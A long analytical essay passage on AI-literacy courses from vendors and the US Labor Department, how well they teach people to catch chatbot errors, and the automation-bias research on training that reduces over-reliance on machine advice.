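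Britain has had trouble with such counts before. During the pandemic, the Department for Education ran a website that pointed people to free digital and numeracy courses. According to Patel (2026), in *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’*, the department's published figures counted web hits as registrations and some courses as complete after a person had viewed the material for three minutes. The statistics regulator raised concerns, and the department paused publication. Patel has no evidence that today's partners count in the same way, but the episode shows why a total is of little use without a definition of completion or a breakdown.

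The government's case is that technology companies already had the courses and the means to reach millions of people, and that training would benefit the economy. Patel found that only four of the 137 courses from Microsoft, Google and Amazon on the programme's website required payment, compared with about 60% of all courses on the site. The government also had a selection of the industry's courses assessed against a public benchmark. To estimate the economic benefit, it assumes that training raises each worker's output by 1%. The average worker produced about £77,000 in 2024, so the gain would be £770 per worker, or £7.7 billion a year for 10 million workers.

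The government calls the 1% figure highly uncertain and promises to monitor the returns. Another problem is that the calculation credits £770 to every trained worker, whether they have learned to catch a chatbot's errors or only to accept more of its answers. A separate government estimate of what AI could add to the whole economy uses adoption itself as the input. In the middle scenario, the share of the economy using AI rises from 5% in 2024 to 19.2% in 2030 and 47% in 2034. Since 19.2% is about 41% of the 2034 level, the government credits 2030 with about 41% of the ten-year productivity gain of 10.1%, or 4.1%, worth £117 billion.

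This is a reasonable way to make a rough forecast for a country, and wider use does help on tasks where AI outperforms the people using it. But a ministry that reasons this way will see slow adoption as the problem to solve, much as a vendor does. In the American programme, the teachers' union wants several things that vendors don't, such as protecting jobs and limiting AI in primary classrooms, and it has used its position to demand some of them. The British government, by contrast, wants workers to use more AI. Putting its name on the courses may make people trust them more without doing much to offset the vendors' interest.

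Carmi, Duarte and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *The Real Cost of the UK's 'Free AI Training for All'*. They report that the 14 foundation courses, which are displayed most prominently on the website, all come from large US organisations and train people on those organisations' own platforms. They looked for lessons on whether to use AI at all for a task and on how workers can negotiate over its use, but these were apparently missing. Duarte runs a non-profit that promotes AI literacy, and the article asks the government to fund such groups, so the critics also have a stake. However, anyone can check their claim about who supplies the 14 courses.

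### A vendor that looked at checking

Vendors can study how well people judge AI output, and Anthropic has published two attempts. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) started from 24 behaviours that it considers signs of safe and effective AI use. Eleven of them are visible in a conversation, such as clarifying a goal, checking a fact or asking the model to explain its reasoning. Anthropic had an AI model check 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 for each of these eleven behaviours.

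In about an eighth of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, meaning a finished item such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users in these conversations gave better instructions but examined the results less. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 13.4 points more likely to supply examples. They were also 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

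Artifacts are a selling point of the product, so Anthropic had little commercial reason to publish this finding. It also suggested innocent explanations. Users may test code by running it or show a draft to a colleague, neither of which appears in the conversation. They may also ask for artifacts when looks matter more than factual precision, as in web page design. The worrying explanation is that a polished document makes people think it has already been checked. The data are correlational and can't distinguish between these explanations. The sample was limited to people who exchanged several messages with Claude, and Anthropic thinks they were probably early adopters.

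Even with a larger sample, the index couldn't measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, because it records whether they check Claude's answers but not whether those answers were right. A person who questions everything would score well, and so might someone who asks a chatbot whether its answer is current and believes the reply.

Anthropic's main advice to users is "staying in the conversation", because conversations in which people built on earlier replies and refined the work were 5.6 times as likely to include a challenge to Claude's reasoning. Longer conversations give people more chances to question Claude, which could explain part of the difference. Following the advice also means using Anthropic's product more. The advice may still be good, but this correlation can't establish that. Anthropic says it hopes to test the causal question later.

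For the second study, published in September 2026, Anthropic asked 129 people how they check Claude's work. About half described comparing it with something outside the conversation, such as source documents, tests, another person or a different AI. Among the 62 people who named an obstacle to checking, the most common was lack of expertise in the subject. Anthropic had expected it to be lack of time. One learner watched gardening videos so they could evaluate Claude's recommendations. Participants also gave 18 accounts of errors that people had missed, and half of those who gave one said the experience had changed how they work. Some now make Claude quote its source before it gives a recommendation, and others approve each step of a long task separately.

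These answers are useful to course designers. If people fail to check because they don't know what a good answer looks like, reminding them to check will achieve little. They need to know where to look or whom to ask, which a course can teach.

However, the interviews have clear limits as evidence about training. The participants had signed up for a course on using AI well and then volunteered for an unpaid interview. Two-thirds of those who answered the survey questions used AI every day. An AI interviewer asked the questions, a model sorted the answers into themes, and a person reviewed at least a tenth of the answers in each theme. The findings rely on self-reports, and only 94 people finished the interview. Anthropic does not claim that they apply to AI users in general.

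The study also could not show whether the course works. The invitation came with the email that confirmed registration, so some of the habits people described probably predated the lessons. Anthropic also kept the answers separate from course progress, for the good reason of protecting privacy, so it could not make even a simple comparison between people who had finished the course and people who had just enrolled. The company plans intervention studies of a tool that prompts users to pause and verify, and so far reports only "directional evidence" from a few businesses.

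Anthropic ends the study with five suggestions for checking work, each with a prompt or feature for Claude. Users can have Claude write a reusable checklist, install the tool that prompts them to pause, have a second Claude agent review the first one's work, or ask Claude to quote the source of each claim. Even the suggestion to consult a human expert starts with Claude searching the user's email for someone suitable. Several of these should help, especially asking for quotations, which people can compare with the original. But about half of the people interviewed described checking against something outside the conversation. The advice turns much of that checking into another task for Claude, and Anthropic doesn't suggest that some work is better done without it.

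### When calibrated users are good business

Vendors can argue that customers who rely on AI sensibly get better results, so they stay longer, cause fewer legal disputes and do less damage to the vendor's reputation. If that is right, vendors will profit from teaching users well, and the conflict of interest mostly disappears. The argument works for some products and some mistakes.

Teaching customers to check an AI product's output could slightly reduce retention. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of a vendor's customers would cancel each year because of a serious error, and another 5% because they have little use for the product. A lesson on checking cuts the first group to 1%, but it also persuades some people that the product doesn't suit part of their work, which raises the second group to 10%. Total cancellations rise from 10% to 11%.

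Now suppose errors are easy to notice, as when generated code crashes. Without the lesson, 20% of customers would cancel over an error and 5% for lack of use. If the lesson again prevents four-fifths of the cancellations over errors and doubles those for lack of use, total cancellations fall from 25% to 14%, so the vendor has good reason to teach it. The vendor gains least when errors are hard to notice, which is when customers need the lesson most, because nothing else will warn them.

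A vendor's pricing also affects its incentives. If customers pay per task, the vendor loses revenue on every task they learn not to give the AI. With a flat subscription, somewhat lighter use doesn't reduce revenue at first and may lower computing costs, as long as people don't use the product so little that they cancel. A subscription vendor therefore risks less revenue by telling users that some tasks are unsuitable.

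Liability provides a motive only if someone can make the vendor pay. The new contract terms for American schools let districts seek damages for misuse of data, but a teacher who hands out an AI-written worksheet with a false date has no comparable claim under the protections that Keierleber lists. Fear of lawsuits could also lead vendors to teach the wrong lesson. A general warning to check all outputs helps a vendor argue that it told users about the risk, even if no one gets better at finding mistakes, and it is much cheaper than an exercise with planted errors.

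Concern for reputation has had a visible effect in schools. Microsoft announced its agreement with the union about a week after New York City suspended AI tools for elementary and middle school pupils and Los Angeles announced restrictions for students of all ages. Microsoft had been negotiating for months, so those decisions can't have started the talks, but Keierleber describes the pledge as an attempt to calm a wider backlash. Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* says the standard gives parents and educators "greater confidence". Parents had complained loudly about privacy and about children's use of AI, and Microsoft responded mainly on privacy. Such public pressure works on harms that people can see and name, and small errors that slowly accumulate in lesson plans are unlikely to provoke it.

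All three motives weaken when customers can't easily leave. Carmi and colleagues cite a slide from US court documents about Google's efforts to get its software into schools: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." Keierleber reports that Google, the leading supplier of technology to American schools, recently told districts that they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features. Thirty-nine Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate. A district that depends this much on a supplier may keep paying even if its teachers are bad at judging the AI's answers, so the supplier has little financial reason to teach them better.

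## What the courses and onboarding screens teach

A vendor with mixed motives can still write a good course. Anthropic, for instance, asks people who take its main course to hunt for factual errors in Claude's answers, which does the product no favours. Six questions help to show whether a course gives people practice in judging AI output or only advises them to judge it:

- Does it give error rates for different kinds of task?
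- Does it show a real failure?
- Do learners meet a wrong answer that nobody has warned them about?
- Does it say when not to use AI?
- Does the test check whether learners can spot errors?
- Does the provider say who gains if learners use AI more?

A vendor could publish error rates for a dozen common tasks, such as summarising a lease or quoting current prices, and state the model and the date, though nobody could do this for everything people ask a chatbot to do. Unannounced errors matter because nobody at work flags the bad answers in advance. These are high standards, and an hour-long course could fail to meet several of them and still do some good.

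The large vendors offer courses for beginners, including OpenAI's AI Foundations, Anthropic's AI Fluency, Google's AI Essentials and Microsoft's AI for Educators, which teaches people to use the company's Copilot assistant. The US Department of Labor's text-message course, Make America AI-Ready, is a useful comparison because the department sells no AI.

More evidence is available about some of these courses than others. Anthropic has put the written part of its 2025 lessons online, but some of the teaching is in videos. *Make America AI Ready*, a Princeton review by Castleman, Hafferty and colleagues, reprints every lesson and quiz from the Labor Department's course. Judgements about the OpenAI, Google and Microsoft courses are based on published descriptions, which may leave out good exercises. In the table, "not described" means that the description doesn't settle the matter.

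| | AI Fluency (Anthropic) | AI Foundations (OpenAI) | AI Essentials (Google) and AI for Educators (Microsoft) | Make America AI-Ready (Labor Department) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Written text of lessons on limitations, delegation and discernment | Descriptions | Descriptions | Full text of lessons and quizzes |
| Error rates by task | No | Not described | Not described | No |
| A real failure | Types of failure, without a case | Not described | Not described | Typical failures in made-up examples |
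| Unannounced wrong answers | Only by chance | Not described | Not described | Only by chance |
| When not to use AI | Learners decide, with Claude's help | Practice in "deciding what to delegate" | Not described | Degrees of caution only |
| Test of spotting errors | Not described | Not described | Not described | No |
| Who gains | Makers and a funder named, gain not stated | Not described | Not described | Not stated |

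No published study appears to go through the vendors' courses item by item. *From Understanding to Creation* (2026), a paper about a university course, names OpenAI Academy and Google AI Essentials in a survey of the field and concludes that courses for non-experts are generally broad rather than deep. Bagiati, Urrea and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Demystifying AI*. They compared five short courses for schoolteachers, including Microsoft's AI for Educators and a different Google course, and judged the content appropriate for an introductory level. However, they measured results by surveying the teachers, and MIT RAISE, one of the groups behind the study, had helped build two of the five courses, including Google's.

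### Anthropic's exercises in finding errors

AI Fluency takes three to four hours and covers four skills. Delegation means deciding which work to give the AI, description means telling it what you want, discernment means judging what it produces, and diligence means taking responsibility for the result. Anthropic built the course on a framework that Dakan and Feller (2025), professors at Ringling College of Art and Design and University College Cork, developed in 2023 and 2024.

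The best exercise is in the discernment lesson of Anthropic's *AI Fluency*. Learners choose a subject they know well and ask Claude for three explanations of one part of it, such as depth of field for a photographer. They look for factual errors and gaps in the reasoning, tell Claude which explanation is weakest and why, and then consider how someone without their expertise would have coped. This is clever because learners can check the explanations against what they already know. A photographer who catches a confident mistake about depth of field has good reason to be careful when Claude explains a subject they don't know, such as tax law.

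But learners may not catch a mistake, because Anthropic plants none. If each explanation had a 5% chance of containing a mistake (an invented figure), only about one learner in seven would see any. The other six would finish a lesson on scrutiny having seen Claude make no mistakes on the subject they know best. Learners who find nothing also can't tell whether they missed something. Anthropic could easily fix this by adding a passage with known errors and listing them on the next page. This fix will matter more as models improve, because fewer learners will find a mistake by chance.

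Anthropic's optional activities include riddles and cryptic crosswords. Claude's wrong guesses are easy to see in a crossword because they don't fit the grid. Learners therefore get useful practice in steering Claude after a mistake, but not in spotting mistakes without a grid to check against.

*A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index*, which Anthropic wrote for teams, has a better exercise called "Spot the gap". A group asks Claude for a document on a topic its members know well, then spends fifteen minutes looking for what seems right but may be wrong, what is missing and which assumptions nobody checked. Looking for omissions is valuable because nothing on the page would alert a reader to a missing break clause. The exercise is optional, though, and depends on Claude making a mistake.

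In its delegation lesson, Anthropic tells learners to decide what to do themselves, what to do with AI and what to let AI handle alone, and says that the goal "isn't to automate everything". Learners then pick a small task, such as drafting an email or planning a meeting, and discuss with Claude which parts need human judgement. Claude may give sensible advice, but learners are asking the vendor's product when to use that product. The exercise also ends with a plan that combines "your strengths and the AI's strengths", which leaves no option for learners who decide to do the whole task themselves.

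The lesson on limitations covers invented facts, out-of-date knowledge, limits on how much text a model can consider at once, and trouble with complex reasoning. Anthropic gives no figures in the written text for how often any of these happen, so a learner can't tell whether Claude invents facts once in ten answers or once in a thousand, or on which subjects it does so.

Anthropic's separate course, *AI Capabilities and Limitations*, has lessons on how models predict text, what their knowledge covers, how much fits in their working memory and how closely they follow instructions, each with a "Try it out" exercise. Stanford University IT, which lists the course in its catalogue, says it covers "where fabrication concentrates" and prepares learners to diagnose a real AI failure. Going by that description, it comes closer than Anthropic's other courses to teaching which answers to doubt, the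 kind of knowledge that Lee and See call specificity.

According to Anthropic, graduates of this second course can look at an "unexpected AI output" and recognise what kind of problem it is. They can use that skill only after noticing that the output is odd. The fee schedule from the online marketplace looked exactly as a fee schedule should, so nobody would have tried to diagnose it. The course also takes another three and a half hours, so many people who finish AI Fluency may never start it.

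AI Fluency ends with an optional assessment for a certificate. The Coursera version, which Anthropic updated in May 2026, has ten modules and one graded assignment, in the last module, so the exercises in finding errors don't count towards the grade unless that assignment repeats them.

Anthropic does fairly well on disclosure. It names the two professors, credits Ireland's Higher Education Authority with some of the funding, and tells learners that they can use any chatbot and need no paid subscription. The web pages have a "Try Claude" link. Anthropic doesn't mention in the introduction that it earns more when people use Claude more, but most adults can work that out. They are less likely to realise that this financial interest affects the delegation lesson more than the one about clear instructions.

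### OpenAI's course and what a pass shows

Learners in AI Foundations pick a task they do every week and work through it in ChatGPT, giving instructions, adding context and reviewing the result, according to Stanford University IT's *AI Foundations*. This has the same merit as Anthropic's photography exercise, since people can usually judge work they do every week. But one task is a small sample. Someone who picks meeting agendas may see no errors, and will learn nothing about how ChatGPT handles invoices.

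OpenAI first ran the course inside ChatGPT, as a pilot with employers such as Walmart and John Deere. OpenAI (2025) said that ChatGPT "acts as the tutor, the practice space, and the feedback loop". Practising in ChatGPT makes sense, but using it for feedback is riskier when the lesson is about checking its output. If ChatGPT gives a false statement in an exercise and the learner accepts it, ChatGPT may not flag the error, because it has no independent way to check the statement. An answer key that people had written in advance would catch the mistake.

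A sister course shows more clearly what OpenAI advises. *ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers* (2025), a blog post by an experienced course developer who took the course on its opening day, lists seven modules, one of them on responsible use. Teachers learn to ask ChatGPT to show its sources before summarising them, to quote them word for word, and to give limitations or conflicting evidence. For critical decisions, OpenAI tells them to open the linked sources. A busy person could adopt these specific habits, and opening the source would have answered the question about the marketplace's fees.

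Other tips are weaker. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT to "explain its reasoning or provide sources", which treats the two as interchangeable. A teacher can check a source, but an explanation is more output from the same system and may be just as wrong. The course also tells teachers that colleagues who use AI weekly save about 5.9 hours, citing research by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, which is also OpenAI's partner in workshops for teachers. The blogger's notes include that figure but no estimate of how often AI makes mistakes.

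OpenAI sometimes explains ChatGPT's failures well. *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* warns parents that ChatGPT can make mistakes even when it gives sources. It may misunderstand a source, misquote it, mix up details from several sources or fill a gap with something plausible. Unlike the advice to "always double-check", this list tells readers what to look for when they open the link.

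Every OpenAI Academy course has a badge test of 10 to 20 questions with a pass mark of 80%. OpenAI draws the questions from a bank of 50. People who don't want the badge can take a course without the test.

A pass is weak evidence of judgement unless many of the questions test it. If a ten-question test covered the five topics of AI Foundations equally, two questions would be about reviewing outputs. A learner who got only those two wrong would still pass.

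Retakes make the test even easier to pass. Suppose a learner knows the answers to 35 of the 50 questions, or 70%, which is below the pass mark. They would have a 36% chance of passing a ten-question test, and a 74% chance if they took it up to three times and learned nothing in between. Fewer such learners would pass a twenty-question test. This matters little if the test is there, as OpenAI puts it, to help people check their own understanding, but it matters more if an employer treats the badge as evidence that someone can be trusted to review AI-written contracts.

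OpenAI could measure judgement with the same question bank. Each question would show an AI answer, and the learner would decide whether to accept it. If a test had ten right answers and ten wrong ones, the score would be:

Score = ½ + ½(a − b)

Here a and b are again the shares of right and wrong answers that the learner accepts. A learner who accepted everything or rejected everything would score 50%. To reach the existing pass mark of 80%, a learner would need discrimination of 0.6, twice that of the untrained users in the earlier invented example. New questions on each retake would also make it harder to pass by remembering which answers were wrong. OpenAI doesn't say in its descriptions of its tests whether any question works like this.

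### Google and Microsoft

The published description of AI Essentials is mostly about getting work done. Google promises help with a "flooded inbox", developing ideas and making more informed decisions. Google also lists critical thinking among the skills, and describes responsible use as identifying AI's potential biases and avoiding harm. Learning about biases is useful, but someone alert to them can still pass on a wrong date. The lessons may well cover factual errors too.

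Microsoft's AI for Educators takes four to five hours. According to Bagiati and colleagues, teachers learn about language models and prompt writing, then use Copilot, Image Creator, Word, PowerPoint and Edge for work such as lesson planning. The course also covers responsible use and awards a digital badge after each of its four modules. Because it covers five Microsoft products, it is partly an introduction to what the company sells. That may be what a school with a Microsoft contract needs, but it leaves less time for checking the products' output.

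Google has also paid for lessons that don't involve its products. *Google, AI Literacy, and the Learning Sciences* (Lee, Madaio and colleagues, 2026), a paper by academics, Google staff and other partners, describes a free game called AI Quests for pupils aged 11 to 14. Players gather rainfall and river data, judge its quality, and train and test a model that predicts floods. They see for themselves that bad data leads to bad predictions. Each quest ends with a video in which the researchers behind the real project explain how they use AI responsibly, which also gives Google some good publicity.

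Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, also provided the initial funding for Experience AI, a set of school lessons. The Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British charity, led the work on their content, and some of the activities need no computer. Both projects teach where errors come from without encouraging pupils to use any particular tool. But they are for children, and understanding a flood model is quite different from deciding whether to trust a chatbot's summary of a lease. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that universities and technology companies seem to have different incentives, and that a company's role as both funder and research partner needs critical examination.

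### First screens, suggested prompts and standing notices

Most people use a chatbot before they take any course about it, and some never take one. Their first lesson is the screen, typically an empty text box with perhaps a few suggested prompts. The prompts help people who don't know what to type, but the vendor chooses them, so they can be as unrepresentative of the product's work as any demonstration.

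The conversational format also teaches people how to regard a chatbot. *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, a lesson in the independent online course The Bullshit Machines, calls the chat window "a marketing masterstroke" because it presents a system that predicts text as a conversation partner, which changes what people expect of it. "Autocomplete" understates what current models can do, but the point about expectations holds. A colleague who says they have just checked a source usually has, whereas the chatbot that quoted the marketplace's fees had not.

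Vendors also warn users in general terms. Many chatbots display a permanent line near the text box saying that the AI can make mistakes. In *Responsible and safe use*, a guide for ChatGPT users, OpenAI explains that answers can be inaccurate or out of date and tells people to keep a human in the loop for important work. These warnings are true and worth giving once, but a permanent notice looks the same beside right and wrong answers, so it can't help users tell them apart and can at most make them warier of every answer.

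In the earlier invented example, untrained users accepted 70% of the AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Suppose a notice makes them warier of all answers but no better at telling right from wrong, so that d′ stays at 0.78. If they then accept only 30% of wrong answers, they will also accept only 60% of right ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, their accuracy falls from 82.8% to 79.8%, because they reject many good answers to catch a few bad ones. If the AI is right half the time, their accuracy rises, but only from 62% to 63%.

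A warning about a particular claim can do more, because it appears beside only some answers. In the single case of the marketplace's fees, such a warning prompted a follow-up question, but only to the same chatbot. A more useful warning would have linked to the marketplace's fee page.

First screens could also show a failure. A vendor could add a suggested prompt that its product often gets wrong, label it as such, and show the correct answer beside the AI's attempt. This would take a new user under a minute, but it would go against the usual advice to product teams to lead with the benefit.

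### A government course with the same aims

The Labor Department ran Make America AI-Ready in late March 2026 with Arist, a company that specialises in text-message courses. Participants received about ten minutes of lessons and quizzes by text each day for seven days. The department says it developed the content itself and Arist delivered it for free, according to Michigan Public's *The Labor Department wants to teach you to use AI more* (2026).

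Castleman and colleagues have some doubts about who wrote the lessons. They ran parts of the text through a program meant to detect AI writing, which rated them as entirely AI-generated. They put little weight on that result, but they think AI authorship could explain some abrupt changes in terminology and some contradictory advice. If Arist or a chatbot drafted the lessons, the comparison with vendors still mostly holds, since neither the department nor Arist makes any of the chatbots the lessons recommend.

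Castleman and colleagues like much of the course, including its reach to people who would never install an app, its emphasis on verification throughout and its honesty about how AI can be confidently wrong. In one quiz question, a coworker submits an AI-written report with a made-up statistic, and the correct answer is that the coworker is responsible. In another, ChatGPT recommends a Mexican restaurant that has become a nail salon. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington Bothell, also called the course "a nice little course in general", though "a little too rosy" in places.

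Some of the advice is better targeted than a standing notice. The department tells learners to verify anything that changes over time, such as opening hours, locations and prices. On the sixth day, learners ask a chatbot for the best restaurants in their area, then refine and fact-check the list. Most people know their own neighbourhood well enough to notice a restaurant that has closed, so the task works much like Anthropic's photography exercise and takes far less time. Both rely on the chatbot happening to make a mistake.

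The third day's quiz is less helpful. A friend says, "I tried AI once and it gave me useless junk," and learners choose the most likely problem. The correct answer is that the friend's prompt was too vague. The other options are that the tool was broken, that AI isn't useful for regular people, and that some people are naturally bad with technology. Vague prompts do produce poor answers, and a beginner who gives up after one attempt may be missing out. But the options leave out the possibility that the friend asked for something the AI does badly. The quiz teaches people to blame their own wording for a bad result, when they could also learn from it something about what the tool can do.

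The course has a similar gap on when to avoid AI. On the first day, the department promises that people will learn when AI saves time and when to do a task themselves. On the last day, the course sorts tasks into low, medium and high stakes. For medical, legal, financial and safety decisions, it advises learners to use AI to explore options and always verify. The advice sensibly becomes more cautious as the stakes rise, but it doesn't tell learners to avoid the chatbot at any level. One of the recommended videos suggests asking a chatbot whether a foraged mushroom is safe to eat. The department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, declined to answer questions about that.

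The quizzes don't test whether people have learned to spot an error, because none of the questions shows an AI answer that contains one. Several wrong options are jokes, such as "AI likes making things up to test you", so someone who skipped the lesson could still guess correctly. Castleman and colleagues gave both right and wrong answers to the same questions and got similar or identical replies.

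The Princeton reviewers' most serious complaint is about privacy. On the last day, the department tells people never to share medical records or income details with AI tools, but earlier lessons suggest that they share their monthly expenses and ask about medical symptoms. Castleman and colleagues say this conflict arises because AI is often more useful when it has more information about you, and they recommend moving the privacy lesson earlier. In the current order, anyone who drops out on day five sees those suggestions but misses the privacy warning.

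All this closely resembles a vendor's course. The department's stated goal is to make AI feel like "a tool you actually want to use", and it opens by asking what people would do with five extra hours a week. It lists more than a dozen tools to try, including chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The list also includes Datawrapper, a chart-making tool that its maker says doesn't use AI. Stockton says the department isn't endorsing any company.

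A course can evidently aim at adoption even when no vendor wrote it. The Labor Department describes the course as part of carrying out the administration's AI Action Plan, and the administration wants Americans to use AI. Arist has an interest too, since it sells training and benefits if it can show that its courses change behavior. Its chief executive, Michael Ioffe, told a conference in March that early data showed the course "very, very meaningfully increases AI usage". He presented this as good news. Michigan Public reports no figures or comparison group for the claim.

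The last question in the course is how often people now use AI tools. Those who answer "a few times a week" get the reply "Great!" The department tells those who answer "occasionally, for specific tasks" not to worry, and challenges them to pick one routine task that week where AI can help. But people who use AI this way may have already worked out which tasks it is good for.

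## Automation bias and the kinds of training that change it

Most of these courses tell learners to check AI output. In the 1990s, researchers tested that instruction on simulated flights and found that it made little difference to how often people followed a machine's wrong advice. Explaining the mistakes people tend to make worked somewhat better. In later experiments, letting trainees see the machine fail also worked somewhat better.

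Automation bias, or favouring a machine's advice over other evidence, leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as when a shop sets its prices from a chatbot's outdated fee schedule. An omission error is missing something because the machine didn't flag it, such as when a tenant relies on a chatbot's summary of a lease and never learns about the break clause. A test that shows people true and false statements measures only commission errors. Omission errors need to be measured separately because they don't involve accepting a false statement.

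### How an imperfect aid changes what people notice

Skitka's *Automation*, a late-1990s report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and some gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but said the other instruments were always right.

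The aid stayed silent for six of the events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong direction. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, although a glance at the instruments would have shown the mistake. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Yet students who had the aid handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for those without it. They responded correctly to 94% of the events that the aid announced correctly and followed 65% of its wrong directions, so their discrimination was about 0.29. Comparing only the total scores would show the benefit but miss the new errors.

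These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when the true figure was 94%, yet they still relied on it too much. A course that merely lowered their opinion of the aid would have made their trust even less accurate, and it might not have made them look at the gauges.

### Why people stop checking

One proposed cause of automation bias is that skipping a check saves effort and usually does no harm. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes how this can reinforce itself. When the aid gives good advice, the user trusts it more and checks it less. If nothing goes wrong, the lighter checking seems justified, and the user checks even less. The more reliable the aid, the longer this can continue before an error interrupts it.

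Their first experiment supports the idea that effort matters. Fifty-six engineering students managed faults in a simulated spacecraft life-support system, most of them with an automated aid. Those with an aid looked at nearly all the readings they needed to confirm its diagnoses of simple faults. They checked less thoroughly when a fault was complex and confirming the diagnosis took several steps, especially if the aid also carried out the repair. Similarly, checking a forty-page summary from a chatbot takes more effort than checking one date.

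Competition for attention is another cause. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency occurs when people handle several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Complacency means monitoring or checking an automated system too little, while automation bias shows up in decisions as commission and omission errors. Someone who never opens a chatbot's sources is complacent even if every answer is right, but makes a commission error only when they act on a wrong one. Parasuraman and Manzey trace complacency and most automation bias to the same lapses of attention.

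People can also check information without taking in what they see. In the 2012 life-support experiment, 18 students followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading that contradicted it. In a second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as participants had made their decision, then asked what they had seen. Of the five people who had followed a wrong diagnosis after opening all the relevant readings, four could not correctly recall what the readings showed. All five would have been scored as careful in a course that counted how often learners opened a source.

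Their own accounts might not have revealed the problem either. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots of highly computerised aircraft, tested in airline-style simulations, often "remembered" seeing signs that they expected but that had not been there. This is a reason to be cautious about interviews in which people describe how they check a chatbot's work.

A third explanation is deference: people believe a machine even when they can see evidence against it. Skitka tested this by asking 70 students to imagine a plane with a burning engine. The computer recommended shutting down one engine, while the gauges pointed to the other. The students made 18 choices, each time seeing the stated reliability of both sources. Some leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, but they showed no overall preference for the computer, and most chose whichever source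 was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulation had probably failed to look at the gauges, rather than looked and dismissed them.

The choice was hypothetical and participants did not operate a joystick, so deference may matter more in real work. The result still suggests that people can use reliability figures well when they have them, though a chatbot user would also need a second source to compare with the chatbot.

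Finally, people may feel that checking is partly the machine's job. People tend to make less effort in a group, which psychologists call social loafing, and Skitka suspected that an automated aid could affect people much as a colleague does. Students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. But they answered that question after the flights, so some may have relied on the aid for other reasons and decided later that the task had been its responsibility.

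### Instructions, briefings and partners

Skitka's second flight experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's directions against the instruments and a second group that they must. They told a third group that they must check and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every direction from the aid. As before, the aid missed six events and gave six wrong directions.

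| Training | Wrong directions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 |
| Told that they must check, with an explanation of the two errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a statistically reliable difference. With it, students still followed 43% of the wrong directions, down from 64%. The word "Verify" had no detectable effect, which suggests that chatbots' standing notices that they can make mistakes may not help much either.

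None of the remedies reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This is probably because a direction from the aid can remind trainees of the lesson, but nothing reminds them when the aid misses an event. To catch it, they have to keep looking even when nothing seems to need their attention. Similarly, a surprising figure in an AI answer may prompt a learner to check it, but nothing prompts them to look for a missing clause.

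Working in pairs didn't help with either error. The second person had to watch the instruments while also doing a set of multiplication problems, much as a colleague who reviews an AI-written report usually has other work. Adding a reviewer may do little if both people assume the machine would have caught any problem.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from making some pilots accountable for their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may have made them careful, or they may have felt responsible because they were careful people. *Check the box!* (2023), a paper on automation bias in hiring, cites a flight simulation in which responsibility for overall performance or for accurate decisions reduced the bias.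 A quiz like the Labor Department's, which teaches workers that they are responsible for an AI-written report, may help some of them, but it can't replace practice in finding errors.

Skitka's training experiment measured how often people followed wrong directions, but not whether the explanation also made them reject right ones. That risk was small in this flight task because a suspicious student could check the gauges at once and still follow good advice. Chatbot users often have no such check. The same explanation could make them reject more answers, both right and wrong, and the experiment can't rule this out.

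### Letting trainees see the machine fail

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology tried showing people automation failures instead of describing them. Elin Bahner led two experiments, both published in full in 2008, with the life-support simulation that Manzey and colleagues later used. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs.

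*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports an experiment in which some trainees encountered false diagnoses during practice, while the others used an aid that was always right and received only a warning that it could fail. Trainees who had encountered false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. But they didn't monitor the system any more closely when the aid reported no fault, so they hadn't learned to watch for faults it might miss.

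Better checking also did not eliminate commission errors. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, about 21% of the participants in that experiment followed it, according to Manzey and colleagues. Most of these people had not fully checked the diagnosis.

Bahner's companion experiment tested the opposite type of failure, in which the aid misses a fault. The researchers told all 23 trainees, who were engineering students (one other was excluded), that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training. Everyone recorded the faults they noticed and got feedback after each practice session, so trainees who had overlooked a fault the aid had missed learned of it.

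Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the trainees who had only been told that failures could happen, 80% also missed this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. The group that had experienced misses also checked more readings while everything seemed normal, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

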